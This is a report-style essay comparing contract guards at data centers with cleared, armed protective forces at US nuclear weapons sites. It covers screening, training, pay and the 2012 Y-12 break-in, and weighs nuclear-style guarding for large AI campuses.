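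No guard force at a commercial site can stop this threat, and even calling the police immediately would not help. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, similarly told Bloomberg Government that a data center could do little to protect itself from a bomb dropped by an F-16.

Governments have to provide the air defenses. Operators and their customers can reduce the harm by keeping copies of data and spare computing capacity at other sites, though Bloomberg Government reported that they had rarely been able to practice switching over in real conditions. Guards first get people out. They can then count the staff, guide fire crews to the right entrance and keep everyone away from the damaged building.

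### Judging guards by the job clients hire them for

Security companies could fairly say that nobody hires these guards to stop bombers or armed robbers. Guards are usually told to observe and report, so a client shouldn't blame a guard earning $22 an hour for staying out of a fight. A client that wants someone to fight intruders needs a different service.

Guards still have to observe and report well, and how well they did so varied widely in these cases. The Auckland guard who described two burglars and their vehicle did what a client pays for. If, as Faulkner said, the Chicago guard was not at his post, he failed at the simplest part of the job. The London security staff were present but obeyed robbers they thought were police officers, and no alarm reached the real police for about an hour. It would be harsh to blame them, but the client still lost the protection it was paying for.

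These cases are too few and too unusual to show how well guards normally perform. In the 2017 Uptime Institute survey described earlier, roughly eight in ten known attempts to get onto members' sites failed. Fences and locked doors probably stopped some of them, and the survey could not count intruders whom nobody noticed.

A client can test the reporting part of the job cheaply. Once a month, it could trigger an alarm without warning, time how long the guard takes to make a practice call to the control room or security company, and check the description the guard gives. If the guard takes 11 minutes to call instead of 3, the thief in the example, who needs 20 minutes, would be gone a minute before the police arrived.

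## How contract guards compare with cleared protective forces

A client that wants guards to fight intruders would need something like the protective forces at US nuclear weapons sites, which the Department of Energy oversees. Most members of these forces hold security clearances.

### What a clearance checks

A security clearance is a federal decision that a person may access classified information. The Department of Energy also uses clearances to control who may handle or guard nuclear weapons material. Applicants list their past homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators then check records and, for higher-level clearances, interview people who know the applicant.

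Clearance officials look for signs of dishonesty and anything someone could use to bribe or blackmail the applicant. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Police Officer I (Experienced)*, a notice for an armed guard job at a weapons laboratory in New Mexico, lists drug use, false information, criminal activity and serious misconduct among the grounds for refusal. State checks mostly look for convictions. A person with large gambling debts and no criminal record could easily register as a guard in Virginia but might well fail to get a clearance.

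A clearance usually takes months, and the higher levels can take more than a year. An unarmed guard in Texas can start work 48 hours after applying to the state. People can't apply for a clearance on their own, because a government agency or a company with classified work has to sponsor them for a job that requires one.

The Department of Energy's main clearance levels are Q, roughly equivalent to Top Secret, and L, roughly equivalent to Secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical, Physical Readiness, Training, and Access Authorization Standards for Protective Force Personnel* (2013) requires a Q clearance for armed guards with access to the larger quantities of weapons material. Armed guards at sites that require no clearance still need a background investigation that covers federal, local and credit records, and the employer must have it repeated at least every 10 years. Careers in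 Government's *Security Police Officer* advertises an armed post that requires only an L clearance and no experience.

Guards who protect weapons material must also stay in the Human Reliability Program, which repeats medical, psychological and drug checks as long as they hold the job. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State, new federal requirements increased monitoring of guards' personal spending and travel, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Locked out guards at Hanford nuclear site reach contract deal*. The guards' union said people who lose the program's certification rarely get it back. Virginia, by comparison, relies on most guards to report their own new convictions.

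None of this shows that someone is good at guarding. An accountant can hold a Q clearance too.

### Cleared guards who work for contractors

Cleared guards can also be contract guards. The federal rules above apply specifically to guards who work for contractors, and the Department of Energy's current agreement for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina is titled *Savannah River Site Paramilitary Security Services* (2023). GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) counted 2,339 unionized contractor guards at the six sites that expected to keep weapons-grade material for the long term.

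Contractor guards at Energy Department sites have an employer, a union contract and a client, much like an Allied Universal guard at a data center. They can also strike. Guards at Pantex, a Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, struck for 44 days in 2007. At Hanford, the contractor locked its guards out for 47 days starting in late November 2024 and covered the site with salaried staff, former guards and guards from other department sites. A data center operator could not easily find replacements with the same clearances and training.

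The department has repeatedly considered making the guards federal employees. GAO concluded that either arrangement could provide effective security if someone managed it well.

### Training, weapons and tactics

The department divides its guards by what they would do in an attack. Unarmed security officers check badges, escort visitors, patrol and assess alarms, which is very close to the job of an ordinary data center guard. Armed officers at the lowest level defend fixed posts. Those at the next level move around the site to keep attackers from reaching their target, and special response teams recapture material if attackers reach it. In September 2008 the six sites had 110 unarmed officers, less than 5 percent of the total, and 447 officers at the special response level.

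Basic training for new armed guards in protective forces lasted 9 to 16 weeks when GAO reported in 2010, and current training appears similar. Centerra-SRS's *Security Police Officer (SPO) I Trainee (25-09)* (2025), a notice for jobs at Savannah River, describes a 15-week course from July 7 to October 16, 2025, or about 600 hours at 40 hours a week. Virginia requires 50 hours of training for an armed security guard.

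The fitness tests are modest for a force described as "paramilitary". Armed guards in mobile defensive roles must run half a mile in 4 minutes 40 seconds and sprint 40 yards from a prone start in 8.5 seconds. Members of special response teams must run a mile in 8 minutes 30 seconds and complete the same sprint in 8 seconds. Most serving guards do not take these tests every year, because a doctor can certify that they would probably pass. The employer tests a random 10 percent, and if fewer than 90 percent of those guards pass on the first attempt, it must test everyone in that category.

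The difference in weapons between cleared protective forces and data center guards is much larger. In 2008 the main weapon at most of the six sites was the M4 rifle, which the US military uses. The protective forces also had belt-fed machine guns, grenade launchers and armored vehicles. Every armed guard in these forces has to pass firearms tests every six months, in daylight and in low light. A guard who fails both attempts with a main weapon loses the authority to be armed and has to retrain.

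Guards also have to fight as a group. A classified 2004 review found that they had historically concentrated more on industrial security and keeping order than on preparing for battle. In 2005 the department began training them to "move, shoot, and communicate" as units. Although these guards already had guns and clearances, the department did not expect its weapons sites to finish the change until late 2011. Some sites bought advanced weapons before properly training guards to use them.

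### A written threat and mock attacks

A classified department document, long known as the design basis threat, specifies how many attackers each site must be able to defend against and what those attackers can do. Each site with weapons-grade material then assesses its weaknesses and writes a protection plan, which federal inspectors test. The guards also take part in force-on-force exercises, in which one group plays the attackers and tries to reach a target.

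A written description of the attackers a site must stop lets planners decide how many guards are enough. If the site must stop five attackers with rifles, an exercise can show whether ten guards can do it. A data center operator that asks only for "robust security" has no such test. The choice of threat is partly political, though, and depends on money as well as intelligence. The department issued new versions of its threat description in 2003, 2004, 2005 and 2008, and the 2008 version generally assumed fewer and less capable attackers than the 2005 one.

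Guards performed effectively in most of the inspections GAO reviewed, although one site got a "needs improvement" rating in 2008. The exercises are informative only if the guards do not know the scenarios in advance. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general found that two guards at Y-12, a weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen computer simulations of four scenarios before the test.

### Pay and retention

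Cleared, armed guards earn considerably more than most contract guards. At Savannah River, trainees earned $22.94 an hour in 2025 and $30.63 once they qualified. Protection Strategies Incorporated's *DOE* (2026) lists $20.81 during training and $34.43 afterward at a Colorado site. Sandia pays $32.74 to $35.54. Centerra Group's *Security Police Officer* (2026) lists $41.37 for an armed job at Department of Energy premises in Washington, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Security Police Officers* (2025) lists $38.75 to $47.60 in California.

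Part of the pay gap is due to location and to these guards being armed. The median company in the Trackforce survey paid armed guards roughly $25 an hour, so Savannah River's $30.63 is about 23 percent higher. The bottom of Livermore's range is 53 percent above the $25.40 that Allied Universal offered for a control room job in Santa Clara, also in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Hanford guards' settlement was worth 23.5 percent over about four and a half years, slightly less than guards in Philadelphia won over four years.

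No one appears to publish a turnover rate for cleared protective forces. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) found that attrition among contractors at nuclear weapons sites was comparable to government rates, but its figures cover all contractor staff, not just guards. Indirect evidence suggests that many guards stay a long time. In 2010 the unions' main worry was that older guards would fail tougher fitness tests before they reached retirement age. This worry helped cause the Pantex strike. It would be an unlikely concern at a security company that loses 50 to 90 percent of its guards a year.

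### Nuclear power plants

Guards at commercial nuclear power plants follow different rules from guards at weapons sites. They work for power companies or those companies' security contractors, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates them. Most don't need a clearance, but the plant has to check their criminal records, assess them psychologically and test them for drugs before they can enter protected areas alone. They are armed and train against mock attackers so they can defend against a threat that the commission defines.

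The main task of guards at nuclear power plants is to prevent sabotage that could release radiation. Guards at nuclear weapons sites must also keep attackers from stealing nuclear material or gaining access to a weapon. People who want "nuclear" security at data centers may mean either model. The power plant is the closer match for an operator that mainly fears sabotage.

### Four kinds of guard

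The table compares typical guards. The column for defense contractors is the least certain, because individual contracts set many of the terms.

| | Ordinary data center guard | Federal building contract guard | Cleared guard at a defense contractor's site | Nuclear weapons site guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | State check, where the state requires one | Federal suitability check | Clearance, often Secret or higher | Usually a Q clearance, with continuing reliability checks |
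| Armed? | Usually not | Usually | Varies | Usually, often with rifles |
| Initial training | 6 to 40 hours of state courses in Texas, Virginia and California | State courses plus federal contract requirements | State courses plus contract requirements | 9 to 16 weeks for armed guards (2010) |
| Legal powers | Roughly a private citizen's | May detain people and seize illegal items | Usually a private citizen's | Limited federal arrest powers, and deadly force to protect nuclear material |
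| Who defines the threat | Client | Federal agencies, by building risk level | Client, within federal rules on classified information | Department of Energy, in a classified standard |
| Testing | Up to the client | Covert tests | Mainly inspections | Inspections and mock attacks |
| Advertised hourly pay | $16.00 to $28.50 | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | $30.63 to $47.60 once trained |

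A federal contract does not guarantee good results. GAO reported that the Federal Protective Service spent almost $1.7 billion on about 13,000 contract guards for federal buildings in fiscal year 2024, or around $130,000 per guard. If they all worked full time, that would be about $63 an hour, well above the $35 estimated earlier for a data center guard paid $22. Even so, the federal guards missed about half of the prohibited items in covert tests. The service also could not always fill its posts, and guard shortages have closed Social Security offices 510 times since 2022.

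### What helps with detecting and what helps with stopping

Weapons, team tactics, the right to use deadly force and having responders on site all help a guard force stop an intruder. In the invented example earlier, an attacker needed 6 minutes after detection and the police arrived after 13. If the guard still took 2 minutes to assess the alarm and 1 to call, but an armed team was 2 minutes away, the team would arrive after 5 minutes, a minute before the attacker finished. If the guard took 4 minutes to assess the alarm, the team would arrive after 7 minutes, a minute too late.

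Few of the expensive differences help a guard notice that intruder. The department's medical standards help a little, since even unarmed officers must have adequate eyesight and hearing and be able to smell burning. A data center guard on an interior patrol needs the same abilities.

Clearances and reliability checks mainly reduce the chance that a guard is a thief or is working for one. They are valuable at a data center too, but they do much less to stop an outsider who deceives an honest guard.

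### The Y-12 break-in

Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at Y-12 in Oak Ridge. They reached the building that stores highly enriched uranium, defaced it and hammered on its wall. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security that year and had a reputation as one of the most secure facilities in the country.

The activists set off several alarms, but nobody promptly sent an officer to investigate, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). An officer inside the building searched the area with a movable camera, although policy allowed this only if the camera was locked in position. The camera showed the activists, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm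 without looking out of the available window or gun port.

Officers who heard the hammering thought it was maintenance workers, who they said often arrived at night without warning. Managers replied that the site had a process for approving such work, and the inspector general could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to reach the scene stayed in his vehicle for a short time, talking to a supervisor on a cell phone. He told investigators that he noticed the activists only when they walked up to the vehicle and "surrendered." He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks. A supervisor finally secured the scene.

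### Alarms, habit and supervision at Y-12

Y-12's layers of security gave the guards several chances to detect the activists. Those chances were not independent, because guards who expect false alarms and unannounced workmen are likely to misread every warning in the same way. A senior official said that false alarms and the habit of sending an officer to look instead of repairing broken equipment may have made the guards complacent. A data center operator with 200 nuisance alerts a day would probably see similar complacency.

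A fixed camera covering the spot where the activists got in had been broken for about six months. The department required sites to start repairing critical equipment within 24 hours, but Y-12 had put cameras in a lower category. When staff tested equipment, they checked only that it was sending a signal. Another security feature had failed, and nobody knew when. If it had been working, the guards would probably have detected the activists as soon as they entered the security zone.

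Guards at Y-12 did not get a list of broken equipment at the start of their shifts, and they often discovered a fault only when they needed the device. A data center guard who reads about a broken camera in the pass-down log is better informed on this point than they were.

One contractor ran the site and its alarms and cameras, while another supplied the guards. Federal officials gave the site good ratings based on the contractors' own assessments. The officials also received a daily list of broken equipment, but nobody worked out what the faults meant together. Under pressure to cut spending, the guard contractor had ended nightly interior patrols and reduced the number of roving patrols.

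In 2005 the inspector general had already found that guards at the Oak Ridge sites spent about 40 percent less time on combat refresher training than the plan required. Some had signed attendance sheets for training they never received.

The first officer to respond at Y-12 had 30 years' experience at nuclear weapons sites, and his employer, WSI-Oak Ridge, fired him. POGO, a government watchdog group, argues in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he took the blame for failures higher up. The inspector general's account suggests that he handled the scene badly, but that most of the failures happened before he arrived.

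After the break-in, an inspector who had come to test the guards found a copy of the next day's test in a WSI-Oak Ridge official's patrol vehicle, the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported. POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* cites a later inspector general's report that found serious faults in the security system even after Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on upgrades.

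One break-in can't show how often cleared forces fail. The activists never entered the building or fought, so the case also shows little about how the guards would have performed in a fight. But it shows that clearances, long experience and heavy weapons do not make up for broken cameras and ignored alarms. An operator can copy the remedies without hiring armed guards, by setting a 24-hour deadline for starting camera repairs, telling guards in advance about night work and making one manager responsible for both guards and alarms. Microsoft's contract with Securitas covers both guarding and technology, which could make the last step easier.

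### Data centers that already require citizenship or a clearance

Cleared guards already protect some data centers. The federal rules for the Department of Energy's guards list "automated data processing centers" among the places those guards may have to protect. The Patriot Group International jobs in Virginia described earlier also require clearances.

More often, job notices mention only citizenship, as in the Iron Mountain notice described earlier. ZipRecruiter's *Contract Data Center Security Jobs* (2026) includes Securitas posts in New Carlisle, Indiana, that require US citizenship under a federal contract. An employer can check citizenship in minutes with a passport, but the check doesn't cover a guard's debts, honesty or drug use, so it should reassure a customer far less than a clearance.

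These notices are too few to show what share of data center posts have such requirements, but they suggest that most of the requirements exist because of government customers, not a general fear of attack.

### The argument for nuclear-style protection

Bloomberg Government reported a suggestion that data center security move closer to that of nuclear plants, partly because so many other services depend on data centers. Dave Wulf, a former Department of Homeland Security official, said all other critical infrastructure sectors rely on AI computing, and asked whether an outage would "ruin the day" for banks, pipelines and hospitals. Even a slight disruption could also have long-term consequences for a company training an AI model.

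Police response time is a better argument for armed guards. A trained team of attackers would probably finish the attack before the police arrived, so if the damage would be severe enough, an operator needs people on site who can fight.

The largest AI campuses could afford armed officers paid and trained like cleared protective forces. Keeping ten on duty at all times would take 42 officers and cost about $4.3 million a year, at Savannah River's $30.63 an hour and the guard industry's average markup. The federal agents who drive nuclear weapons material between sites spent about a third of their time in training. If the officers did the same, the campus would need 63 of them, at $6.4 million a year plus weapons and vehicles. The $6.4 million is roughly the price of 13 AI servers at half a million dollars each, and a large AI campus has thousands.

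However, ten officers might not be enough. The smallest of the six guard forces in GAO's study had 223 members, enough to keep about 53 on duty. A force that size would cost around $23 million a year at the same pay and markup, not counting extra time for training.

### The case against

A client with 400 sites would need about 25,000 trained officers to keep ten on duty at each. That is nearly 11 times as many guards as the six weapons sites had in 2008, and it would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Most of these sites have little that a trained team of attackers would want to attack, and customers can often move their work elsewhere if a site goes down.

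Recruiting guards might be harder than paying them. A clearance takes months and training takes about 15 weeks, and many applicants would fail one or the other. A company without classified work could not sponsor clearances. It could check credit records and references and run drug tests where the law allows, but it would not have the government's investigators. Converting the weapons sites' guards took more than six years, so a commercial operator that started with unarmed guards is unlikely to finish quickly.

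Legal authority is a more fundamental obstacle. Guards at weapons sites may use deadly force to protect nuclear material, and federal law gives them limited powers of arrest. A private company can arm its guards with rifles but cannot give them those powers. Its guards generally could not shoot a thief for carrying away a server, so much of their extra firepower would be useless against theft. Congress could change the law, but it would have to decide whether protecting any computer justifies killing someone. The arrest powers matter less. GAO found that guards at the six sites had not used them to make an unassisted arrest for more than 25 years.

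Nuclear-style guarding is also poorly suited to preventing theft over a network. A uranium thief has to carry the material out past the guards, but guards can't stop someone from copying an AI model over the internet. Fences and armed guards do protect against people who want to destroy equipment or attach a device to it.

These objections are strong enough to rule out weapons-site guarding for ordinary data centers. They are weaker for the few campuses whose destruction would cause national harm, especially if those campuses do classified work and their operators can sponsor clearances. Even there, operators should define the threat in writing and run mock attacks before giving guards rifles, because otherwise nobody would know how many armed guards the campus needs or whether they could defeat an attack. Without new federal requirements, each owner has to decide which attackers to prepare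 for.
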